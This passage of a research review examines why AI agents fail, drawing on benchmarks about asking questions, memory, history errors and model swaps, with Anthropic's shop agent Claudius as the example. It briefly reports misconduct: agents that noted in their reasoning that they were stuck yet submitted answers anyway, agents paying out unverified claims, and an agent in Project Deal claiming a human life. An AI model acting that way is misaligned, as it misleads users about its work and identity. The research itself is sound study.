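*Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the three-arm design. It tested agents on writing fixes for 500 real reports of bugs and missing features in open-source Python software. In the full arm, the agent received the original report and the developers' discussion of it. In the hidden arm, it received only a summary that GPT-4o had written to leave out the details needed for a solution. In the interaction arm, it received the same summary but could question a simulated user who had the whole report.

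Every model did better when it could ask questions than when it couldn't, and better still with the full report. When they had to ask, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku reached about 80% of the success rate they had with the full report. The open models DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B reached 59% and 54%. Asking raised Haiku's success rate by 74% over the hidden arm. Missing facts therefore caused much of the agents' drop in success in the hidden arm. Sonnet still did surprisingly well with the summaries alone, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that models that program well can find missing details by reproducing the error.

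In the interaction arm, the simulated user could say which files needed changing. Sonnet fixed 59.5% of the problems when it had obtained this information and 37.9% when it had not. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the information, because Sonnet decided when to ask. It got the file locations in only 9% of cases, and these may have been problems of a different kind.

The success of the interaction arm also depended on its instructions, which told the agent that the user was holding back helpful details and that it should ask about them. When the instructions did not mention questions, the models almost never asked any. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues mixed full reports with summaries and told the agents only that they could ask if something was unclear. Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the summaries. With stronger encouragement, that fell to 18%,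 and it asked needlessly about only 3% of the full reports. It had evidently been able to recognise many of the gaps it had ignored before.

Other models did not respond this way. Qwen 3 Coder, an open model from Alibaba, asked no questions under any of the instructions. With moderate encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions about 91% of the summaries but also about 95% of the full reports, so its questions had little to do with whether anything was missing.

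These results cover only the first three turns of each run, and some gaps become visible only once the work is under way. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built tasks around such gaps. Annotators at Scale AI introduced three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks by removing a detail, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One database task, for example, requires the agent to count "quick pit stops" but does not define quick. The agent could use a tool to question a simulated person, who supplied the missing detail only if the question was about one of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could look at the data, but only 11% when it had to find them from the description alone.

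Each agent had three attempts per task, and the table gives the share of tasks that it solved at least once.

| Model | Database tasks, all details supplied | Database tasks, agent may ask | Software tasks, all details supplied | Software tasks, agent may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

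When the agents could not ask for the missing details, they solved almost nothing. This was expected because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could hardly ever solve without those details and that at least one model could usually solve with them. The difference in results between giving agents the details and making them ask is more informative. These were capable models from early 2026, yet they mostly failed to get information they could have had by asking one question.

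However, the drop makes the agents look worse at asking than they were, because a task counts as solved only if the agent closes every gap. If an agent has a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps, independently of the others, it finds all four in 13% of attempts (0.6⁴). Given three attempts, it finds all four at least once 34% of the time. That is close to the 39% that Opus 4.6 achieved on the database tasks, where it asked about 61% of the gaps and GPT-5.4 asked about only 23%.

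An agent may fail to ask because it does not notice that a fact is missing, or because it notices and carries on anyway. Trinh and colleagues used a language model as a judge to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and showed little sign of noticing a gap. In 45% of the Claude failures that the judge attributed to poor alignment with the task, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. A judge's labels are weak evidence of cause, but a training experiment is consistent with them. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded an open model with 32 billion parameters for useful questions and penalised it for useless ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. The failure to ask seems to be partly a habit that training can change,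 though each test covered only 30 tasks.

### Facts that agents had and did not use

A model that gets an answer may not use it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, gave models 341 vague requests for games, small apps and websites, and let them question a simulated user before writing a requirements document. The questions consistently improved the documents and helped with the programming that followed. But the models that were best at drawing out information did not always write the best documents. Running a model inside the software of a coding agent made its questioning more effective without improving the documents. The models apparently left some of what they learned out of the documents.

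An experiment in a simulated bank measured the problem more directly. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, gave customer service agents 97 tasks, such as replacing a lost card or disputing a payment. The bank's rules and product details are spread over 698 documents, and a typical task depends on about 19 of them. Shi and colleagues changed how the agents got at these documents:

- with no documents, the agents succeeded about 2% of the time;
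- with search tools, they averaged 17% to 19%, depending on the tool, and the best combination of model and tool reached 25.5%;
- with exactly the documents that the task required, they averaged 32%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 39.7%.

Agents scored 13 to 15 points higher when given the right documents than when they had to search for them, so missing facts caused some of the failures. But even with every necessary document, the agents failed in about two thirds of the runs. Incomplete documents probably don't explain these failures, because two independent reviewers had checked for each task that a person could complete it using only those documents.

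In some failed runs, the agent had the fact it needed but didn't use it. In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and the bank automatically rejects credit increases while a dispute is pending. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them, so the bank rejected the increase. In another task, the system has told the agent that a dispute is still under review, but the customer claims that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents paid out without checking. More documents would not have helped with either task. Claudius's generosity with discounts was a similar failure if it had the relevant figures.

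### What else a supplied fact tells the agent

The main weakness of this design is that showing the cost beside a customer's request also reminds the agent to think about costs. Part of a shopkeeper's job is to pick that figure out from thousands of other details, so a researcher who supplies it does some of the agent's reasoning for it.

In another arm of the bank experiment, Shi and colleagues put the entire collection of documents into the prompt. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro then succeeded in at most about 12% of runs, against 33% when they received only the documents they needed. The agents had all the necessary facts in both arms, so the difference came entirely from leaving out the other documents. The shorter input may have been easier to handle, or the selection may have told the agents which rules applied. A researcher could test this by supplying the whole collection with the necessary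 documents marked. If marking them helped as much as removing the rest, the length of the input would not be the problem.

Agents in the other experiments received a similar hint. Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agents in the interaction arm that details were missing, so the 80% that the two Claude models reached measures what they could do once they knew that. When Trinh and colleagues supplied all the details, they also drew the agent's attention to the three to five places where it was most likely to go wrong.

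For the tungsten cubes, a researcher could vary how prominently the cost appears. One arm would omit it, another would attach a supplier's price list with the cube among several hundred other products, and a third would show the cost beside the request. Suppose Claudius sold below cost in 60%, 45% and 20% of runs. Having the fact would then have reduced the rate by 15 points, and having it pointed out by another 25. A fourth arm could leave out the figures and tell Claudius to check its costs before quoting a price. If it looked up the cost and stopped selling at a loss, it could already get the fact and had only needed a reason to look. The second version of the shop displayed purchase costs permanently, which was a strong form of emphasis.

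Putting the cost beside the request also emphasises it, which helps the agent, so failures in this kind of test are easier to interpret than successes. If Claudius still sells at a loss, the cause was not a missing fact, provided that the added text has not confused it. A sensible price is ambiguous, because Claudius may have lacked the number or may only have needed a reminder to use it.

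## Changing what the agent remembers

Supplying a missing fact doesn't show whether the agent never had it or lost it. To test whether the agent lost it, the researcher has to change the agent's memory without adding new information. The simplest change is to add or remove a memory tool, such as a notepad. The researcher can also show the agent more or less of its history, or keep the amount the same and edit the content.

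Suppose Claudius bought a tungsten cube three weeks ago and a customer asks for one today. If Claudius has a notepad, it sees the price it paid only if it wrote that down and now reads the note. If it has a longer history, the invoice is already in its input, along with three weeks of office chat and every discount it gave. A researcher can keep the invoice, delete the discounts and run Claudius again to see whether the old discounts made new ones more likely.

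### How much history the agent sees

In Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business, the agent normally sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history. Backlund and Petersson also ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with limits of 10,000 and 60,000 tokens, five times at each setting. The agents with more history did worse, which suggests that losing facts was not the main cause of their failures.

Backlund and Petersson attribute this to a general tendency of language models to do worse when they have more to read, although in theory a model can pick out what matters from an input of any length. That may be right, but five runs per arm are few when results vary so much. At the standard setting, GPT-4o mini increased its net worth in only two of its five runs, and the other three failed early without significant sales. One more success or failure could have changed an arm's average considerably. A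 longer history also contains more of the agent's own mistakes, and this test cannot separate their effect from the effect of length.

Backlund and Petersson then compared the average day each model stopped selling with the average day its memory filled up.

| Model | Days until memory was full | Days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
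| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input cannot be the only reason for the decline. They added that all these models accept at least 100,000 tokens, far more than they received, and that agents limited to 10,000 tokens declined too.

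The correlation is weak evidence because it is calculated from nine averages, and one of them, Gemini 2.0 Pro's, has an outsized effect on it. Without that model, the correlation rises to 0.81. Even that would not show that a full memory causes sales to stop, because a model that does little in each simulated day takes more days to fill its memory and gets through more days before it has had many chances to go wrong.

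The input grows until the memory is full and then stays the same length, so if growth were the problem, sales should stop before the memory fills. Lost facts should cause harm afterwards, when the oldest history starts to drop out. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped after the memory had filled. The table is therefore evidence against growing length, as Backlund and Petersson argue, but lost facts remain a possible cause for those seven models. The transcripts make lost facts a less likely trigger, since the typical collapse began with a false belief about a delivery date that was still in the agent's memory.

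### Notes that the agent never read

All the agents in this test also had three memory tools: a scratchpad, a store of labelled entries and a searchable database. The test therefore did not measure the value of these tools. GPT-4o mini used them about equally often at all three history limits, even though an agent with a short history has more reason to take notes.

Backlund and Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries on its scratchpad, covering sales, stock and whether the day had been good or bad, but never retrieved them. The person who ran the same business for comparison used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which a shopkeeper needs again.

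Sonnet's notes may still have been useful. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them could have helped the model reason. The notes could also have kept facts in the model's context, because each summary became part of the history when Sonnet wrote it. A stock figure that Sonnet copied into every day's summary would stay within the last 30,000 tokens indefinitely. A researcher could test this by comparing an agent with no scratchpad, one that can write notes but not read them back, and one with the normal scratchpad. If the agent did as well with the write-only scratchpad as with the normal one, any benefit would come from writing the notes.

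### Removing memory from phone agents

In *MemGUI-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed memory from agents that operate Android phones by reading the screen, tapping and typing. Most of the benchmark's 128 tasks require the agent to carry information from one screen or app to another. In one task, the agent has to collect apartment details from a listings site, look up a company's address, work out the commute and record the analysis in a notes app.

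The researchers distinguish short-term memory, which holds what the agent has seen and done during the current attempt, from long-term memory, which carries lessons from one attempt to the next. They removed or extended these memories in four agents on a sample of 40 tasks, with up to three attempts per task. The table gives the results for the two stronger agents.

| Agent and change | Solved on the first try | Solved within three tries |
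|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2, unchanged | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Agent-S2, no long-term memory | 17.5% | 25.0% |
| Agent-S2, no memory of either kind | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| M3A, unchanged | 32.5% | 47.5% |
| M3A, no short-term memory | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| M3A, entire conversation kept | 52.5% | 70.0% |

Agent-S2 solved 18 of the 40 tasks within three tries with long-term memory and 10 without it. By the rough formula given earlier, the 95% interval for this 20-point difference runs from about 0 to 40 points, although comparing the two conditions task by task might narrow it. Half of the difference appeared on the first try. Memory can help on a first try because the benchmark contains pairs of similar tasks, so an agent can apply lessons from one task to another.

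Agent-S2 solved 27.3% of all 128 tasks on the first try and 49.2% within three. Liu and colleagues credit this 21.9-point gain to long-term memory, but extra tries also help agents without it. One such agent, T3A, rose from 22.7% to 42.2%. The test that removed long-term memory is better evidence because it compares the same agent with and without that memory, over the same number of tries.

Removing short-term memory made the stronger agents unusable. M3A solved 13 tasks on the first try with it and only one without it, and the share of required details that M3A recalled and used correctly fell from 35.1% to zero. The results of two smaller agents barely changed, but those agents had solved at most 7.5% of the tasks on the first try even with short-term memory, so their scores could not fall much.

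This result is less informative about the cause of mistakes than its size suggests, because an agent that cannot remember the previous screen will fail at almost any task, whatever made it fail before. Removing the memory shows that M3A's successes depended on it, but not that the unchanged agent failed because it had forgotten something.

Extending the memory is a better test of that. M3A normally works from a condensed record of its earlier steps. When Liu and colleagues gave it the entire conversation instead, it solved 21 of the 40 tasks on the first try, up from 13, and its success rate on the full set rose from 32.8% to 51.6%. The longer record contained only what the agent had already seen or written, so new information cannot explain the gain. Part of the gain may have come from the agent having its earlier reasoning to build on, but facts lost from the condensed record are the most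 natural explanation for many of the failures that disappeared.

More history therefore helped M3A, while it seemed to harm the vending agent. The phone tasks require exact details, such as a price or an address, from a fairly short run of steps. M3A also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is a stronger model than GPT-4o mini and has a context window of a million tokens. The comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered.

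An automatic grader built from several language models decided which tasks the agents had solved. Compared with human judgement, the version Liu and colleagues used missed 20% of real successes, and 17.5% of the successes it reported were failures. Errors of that size matter little for M3A's fall from 13 tasks to one but could account for some of the smaller differences.

### A history with errors in it

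Giving an agent more history changes both the length of its input and its content. To separate the two, researchers keep the length fixed and edit the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of edit:

- repairing the errors in the history, or replacing it with one that contains none;
- attributing the same words to a different source;
- replacing the history with irrelevant or idealised text of the same length;
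- inserting an error, an outdated figure or a summary into a run that contained none.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used controlled errors to study why models get worse during long tasks. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. The researchers supplied the facts and the plan, so the model only had to carry out the plan.

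Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the first group tested, the open model Qwen3 32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs. Some decline is inevitable, because each turn is another chance to go wrong. A model that makes an error in 1% of turns throughout will complete 15 turns without one 86% of the time (0.99¹⁵). But the error rate per turn also rose as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the rise was not due to old errors making later totals wrong.

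The rising error rate could come from the length of the conversation or from the errors already in it. Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the invented answers were correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length was one cause. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, so errors in the history also caused new errors.

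Larger models handled long histories better than smaller ones did, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Three open models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but got worse as the researchers added mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because training teaches language models to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another wrong answer.

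Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Qwen3 versions that reason this way still had stable accuracy at turn 100, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to favor a correct answer over a likely continuation. Their past reasoning was also missing from the history, and they worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers.

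Sinha and colleagues also tried two repairs. Telling the model to check its previous total before continuing helped some models at first, but the checks used up the context window, and other models made mistakes in the checks. Showing a Gemma model only its most recent turns worked better, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. But this task needs only the latest total, while a shopkeeper may need an invoice from three weeks ago.

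To see whether agents fail this way in more realistic settings, Sinha and colleagues read annotated transcripts of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20%, 48% and 33% of the runs. Like all labels assigned from transcripts, these don't establish the cause. An agent that repeats its errors may be following its own bad example, or whatever caused the first error may still be present.

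### A history of cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied games in which two or three copies of a model play together for up to 500 rounds. In each round, a player can cooperate, which benefits the group, or defect, which protects or enriches the player but harms the others. The models were instructed to aim for the highest total payoff in the long run. A group that stops cooperating earns less over time, so its members fail at the goal they were given.

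The researchers varied how many past rounds they showed the players, from none to 80, for seven models and four games. They report that cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the open model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time with two rounds of history and 20.6% with 80. Some declines were slight, such as Mistral 7B's drop from 37.8% to 34.8% in the trust game, a two-player game in which mutual cooperation gives each player 10 points.

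Liu and colleagues tested whether length or content was responsible by keeping 80 rounds of the trust game in view but replacing the oldest 78 with invented records of mutual cooperation. The table compares this with the two unedited conditions.

| Model | Cooperation with 80 real rounds | With only 2 real rounds | With 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.9% | 50.8% | 97.4% |
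| Gemma 3 12B | 9.5% | 51.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.2% | 45.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 28.7% | 36.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 34.8% | 37.8% | 45.4% |

Length alone cannot explain the collapse in cooperation, because the models cooperated much more with an equally long, idealised history of invented rounds. But comparing the two histories overstates the damage done by the real records, because the invented rounds also gave the players an example to follow. All five models cooperated more with the invented rounds than with a short, real history. For Llama 3.3, removing the 78 real rounds raised cooperation by about 44 points, and putting the invented ones in their place raised it by another 47.

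The effect also fades as more of the history is real. When 40 of the 80 rounds were real, Llama 4 Scout's cooperation fell back to 11.6% and Gemma's to 10.6%. The players generate these real rounds themselves, so a better start leads to a better later record.

A separate test used the traveler's dilemma, in which players do best together by making high claims but can gain by undercutting each other. Liu and colleagues gave models an invented history of either 78 rounds of complete cooperation or 78 rounds that mixed complete cooperation and complete defection. The effect depended on the model. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time with the first history and 3.1% with the second, while Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout cooperated almost always with either.

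In another version of the trust game, Liu and colleagues let one player see two past rounds and the other see 80. Llama 4 Scout cooperated 32.3% of the time with the short history and 4.2% with the long one. The design is useful because both players are in the same game and have been through the same events, and only their memory differs.

Reasoning protected the models in the adding task, but it sometimes did harm here. With 80 rounds in view in the trust game, Llama 3.3 cooperated every time when it had to answer at once and 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues chose this example because reasoning hurt Llama most in that game. Gemma earned more in the same game when it reasoned. A model that reasoned could ignore the past answers in the adding task because they were irrelevant to the next sum, but a partner's past behaviour is relevant in a repeated game, and reasoning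 about it can lead a model to retaliate.

### The same words from a different speaker

An agent may treat a statement differently depending on who made it. For example, Claudius may have written early in a run that a cube costs $30, and it could later see that sentence as its own message, a stored note or a customer's claim. If the price is wrong, the source may affect whether Claudius notices.

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment mentioned earlier. Models openly corrected a wrong claim more often when it seemed to come from outside their own reasoning. The increase was statistically significant in ten of the 12 combinations of model and subject they tested. Since the claim's wording was identical, the models must often have been able to recognise the error but failed to point it out when it appeared in their own reasoning.

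In most of the mathematics experiments, models corrected a claim most often when it was labelled as a stored memory, while in logical deduction, labelling it as a user's message worked best. This suggests an easy test when an agent keeps repeating a wrong figure: the researcher can move the figure from the agent's earlier reasoning into a note and see whether the agent now questions it.

Chen and colleagues measured whether the model explicitly corrected the claim in mathematics and logic problems. An agent running a shop could correct a figure and still make the sale. A researcher would also need to relabel some true claims, because if Claudius began to "correct" accurate costs too once they were labelled as coming from a note, the new label would have made it more suspicious in general without making it better at finding errors.

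### Summaries and what they leave out

Many agents shorten their history by replacing old messages with a summary, a step developers call compaction. A summary can leave out a fact, and it can also make a passing mistake last. If Claudius misreads an invoice, it can still catch the error by rereading the invoice in its history. It can't do that once a summary with the wrong cost has replaced the invoice.

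Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Min and colleagues varied how much an agent's history was condensed. They used AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and picked 590 points at which the history had been condensed. At each point, Min and colleagues rebuilt the situation by repeating the agent's recorded actions, then let the agent continue with either the new summary or a less condensed history. They ran each version three to five times.

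If the agent succeeded less often with the summary, that would mean summarizing had hurt its performance at that point. To find out why, a researcher could add missing facts back to the summary one at a time, running the agent again from the same point each time. If adding back one supplier's price fixed the mistake, leaving it out was the problem. If no single fact fixed it, the summary might have lost something more diffuse, such as the agent's reasons for an earlier decision.

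With three to five runs per arm, the result at any single point is uncertain, so only the pattern across many points can be convincing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also note that nobody measured whether the rebuilt situations matched the originals. Both arms need to start with the apps in the same state. Otherwise, the comparison mixes the effect of the summary with the effect of different app states.

A mistake can also come from both the memory and the current instructions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention a study of chat systems with stored memories in which Xiao and colleagues repaired the user's question, the memory or both, and then let the conversation continue. Repairing only the memory would miss failures in which the question was also defective.

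### Errors that outlast the history

The effects of an agent's mistake can also last outside its memory. When Claudius gives a customer a discount code, deleting the conversation from its history does not cancel the code. Without a record of the code, Claudius may be less able to deal with the consequences if the customer uses it.

In the ChainSWE experiment, the share of bugs that coding agents fixed was 22.4 percentage points higher when they started from correct repairs than when they inherited software from earlier attempts. The experiment changed the software, not the agents' history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp attribute 48% of the downstream failures to the inherited software, but dividing the 22.4-point difference by the 63.5% of bugs that agents failed to fix in that software gives only 35%. The 48% may rest on a narrower count, such as one that leaves out the first bug in each chain, where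 the agent inherits nothing.

Resetting an agent's conversation would not have prevented those failures, because a new agent with no memory of the earlier attempts would still have to work with the same damaged code. It might do better than the old agent because it would have no earlier bad reasoning to follow, or worse because it would not know where the damage came from. To separate these effects, a researcher needs to test all four combinations of original or cleared history and damaged or repaired software.

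If Claudius sold its cubes at a loss and a researcher edits the history to show a profit, the edited record will contradict the shop's bank balance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn that an agent would not normally encounter a repaired history in a damaged world. Claudius might start investigating the missing money, and the researcher would then be measuring its reaction to the inconsistency. To avoid this, the researcher has to change the bank balance along with the history.

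### Finding the fault in Claudius's memory

Claudius announced that it would abolish its discount codes but was offering them again within days. Its memory or its surroundings could have caused this in at least four ways, and the changes described here should produce different results for each.

| If the discounts returned because... | Repeat the decision next to each new request | Delete old discounts from the history | Show only the latest messages |
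|---|---|---|---|
| the decision had dropped out of view | They stop | No change | No change |
| the decision was in view but buried in other text | They stop or become rarer | Little change, unless this removes much of the text | Rarer if the decision is among those messages, otherwise no change |
| Claudius was following its own past discounts | Rarer, if the decision outweighs the examples | They stop or become rarer | Rarer, unless the latest messages include discounts |
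| customers still held valid codes | Old codes still work, but new ones stop | Old codes still work | Old codes still work |

A complete log records exactly which text the model received, so it would show, without any new runs, whether the decision to abolish the codes was still in the context window when Claudius offered the next one. If the decision was missing, restoring the original message and running the agent again would test whether losing it mattered.

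If the mistake stops when the agent gets back something it once knew, and nothing new, then lost memory was the cause. The best evidence of this here is that M3A improved when given its entire conversation. As with a supplied fact, the test needs a control, which puts a different old message of the same length in the same position.

If repairing past errors in the history helps more than restoring lost facts, an earlier mistake is causing the later one. Deleting forty old discounts might prevent the forty-first, but it cannot show why Claudius gave the first, which had no earlier discount to follow. To find that cause, the researcher has to return to the first customer's request and change the facts, the persona or the model at that point.

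More memory harms an agent when the added text contains bad examples or when the agent cannot pick out what it needs. In the first case the agent needs a corrected record, and in the second it needs a shorter or better organised one. Cutting off old messages helps in both cases, but it also discards invoices, promises and decisions. A small context window is therefore risky for an agent running a shop, even if the agent sells more with it in a five-run test.

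## Substituting a stronger model

If Claudius still sells cubes at a loss after a researcher has supplied the cost and restored the old records, the cause may be the model itself. To test this, the researcher can run another model, usually a newer or larger one, in the same shop.

Swapping in a stronger model is easy, but it changes all four suspected causes at once. If the stronger model succeeds, the operator learns that the mistake was avoidable with the shop as it was, but not why the old model made it. That may be enough for an operator who only wants the losses to stop, but one who has to keep the old model learns little about what to repair.

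If the stronger model makes the same mistake, both models may have lacked a fact that no model could get from the shop. They may also share a tendency to make it, which is quite likely if the same developer trained both, or the problem may be too hard for either of them.

To narrow the possible explanations, the researcher can ask both models, outside the shop, what a tungsten cube costs. If neither gives the right price, the improvement cannot be due to the new model having learned it in training. The researcher can also check the log to see whether the new model searched for the price before quoting one. If it did, the old model could have looked it up too.

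### Two models in one market

When Anthropic upgraded the model in Claudius's shop, it also changed other things, but it later ran a controlled swap of models with real goods. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that Anthropic held in December 2025 for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Anthropic turned the answers into a system prompt for that employee's agent and gave the agent $100 to spend.

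The agents traded over Slack. A program gave them turns in random order, and each could then list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They had no set procedure for negotiating and wrote to each other in ordinary language. The employees could not intervene, even to approve a sale.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know this until the end. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people handed over the goods afterward.

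Random assignment meant that people with more desirable goods were no more likely to get the better model. Many participants also had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results under both models. The table gives its main estimates. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

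| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

These effects are large for such a small market. The median price was $12, and the average participant in the real market made about five deals, counting purchases and sales. The effect on the chance of selling an item was not statistically significant.

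For example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with an Opus agent and $35 with a Haiku agent. The Opus agent's opening price was $60 and several interested agents bid it up, whereas the Haiku agent started at $40 and let a buyer negotiate it down, so part of the gap arose before any bargaining. Haiku may have had less accurate information about ruby prices, reasoned less carefully about the opening price, or been more inclined to please a buyer. The experiment established that changing the model changed the price, but not which of these differences was responsible.

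Anthropic acknowledges a further weakness in the price estimates. Prices exist only for items that sold, and which items sold was not random. If Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, the estimates might overstate how much better they were at getting a good price.

Some of the two extra deals may also have been deals that people with Haiku agents would otherwise have made, since when an Opus agent buys a lamp, no other agent can buy it. So giving everybody Opus would not necessarily produce two more deals each. The real market, in which everybody had Opus, accounted for slightly less than a quarter of the 782 deals in the four markets.

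Participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

Swapping in a stronger model can therefore expose a poor decision that looks normal in the transcript. Selling an old bike for $38 seems reasonable until another agent sells it for $65. A competent person might also have accepted $38, so the first sale may not strictly have been a blunder, but the second shows that the seller could have done better.

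### Instructions to bargain hard

Some participants had asked their agents to be pleasant to colleagues, while others wanted them to start with very low offers. Claude read the interviews and marked which participants had asked for aggressive bargaining. Anthropic then compared those participants' results with everyone else's.

Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also stated asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions also had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. A general failure to follow instructions probably doesn't explain this, because the agents followed instructions about style very well. One participant asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent role-played wiping away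 tears and gazing at sunsets throughout its negotiations.

Anthropic concluded that the quality of the model mattered much more than the instructions. However, the comparison is uneven because Anthropic assigned the models at random, while participants chose their own instructions. People who ask for hard bargaining may own different things or value them differently. It is also unclear whether the adjustment for asking prices was right. It removed a confound if aggressive sellers had more valuable goods, but it removed part of the effect of being aggressive if they asked for more for the same goods.

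The estimates for the instructions were also imprecise. Working back from the published p-values gives rough 95% intervals:

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | Effect of aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 points (0 to +13) | +5.2 points (−8 to +18) |
| Price paid as a buyer | −$2.45 (−$4.40 to −$0.50) | +$0.56 (−$3.30 to +$4.50) |

The two estimates for the chance of a sale are almost the same. For buyers, the interval for aggressive instructions includes a saving as large as the one from using Opus. The experiment therefore didn't detect a difference from instructions, but it doesn't show that the difference was small. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that how people prompted their agents affected performance. A better test would keep asking prices the same and give each participant's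 agent an aggressive prompt in one market and a friendly one in another, assigned at random.

### The duplicate snowboard

When the participants met to exchange their goods, one of them received a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The goods came from an all-Opus market, so the stronger model made this mistake.

The agent most likely didn't know that he already had the same board. The interview was short, and he may have said that he liked snowboarding without saying which board he had. An agent could not have worked that out by reasoning, however well it reasoned, and could not ask him once the market had opened. But he may have described the board in the interview, and the agent may have used the description as a guide to his taste without realizing that he wouldn't want a second one. Anthropic remarked on how accurately Claude had modelled his preferences, but did not establish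 why it bought the board.

The interview transcript would show whether the agent had been told that its user already owned that snowboard. If it had not, a researcher could add a line saying that to the system prompt and run the market again. Replacing Opus with an even stronger model would be a poor way to investigate, because the new agent might avoid the purchase just by spending the money on something else.

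More information is less likely to have prevented another odd behavior. While arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, an agent claimed it had been busy moving into a new place and now had a chair that was good to talk about. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a human on the internet.

### Better averages and bad runs

Vending-Bench, the simulated vending machine business, tests models over a much longer series of decisions. Backlund and Petersson published the first ranking in February 2025. They ran each model five times and compared the models with one person, who ran the business once, for five hours, without knowing the task beforehand.

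| Shopkeeper | Average final net worth | Net worth in the worst run | Fewest units sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

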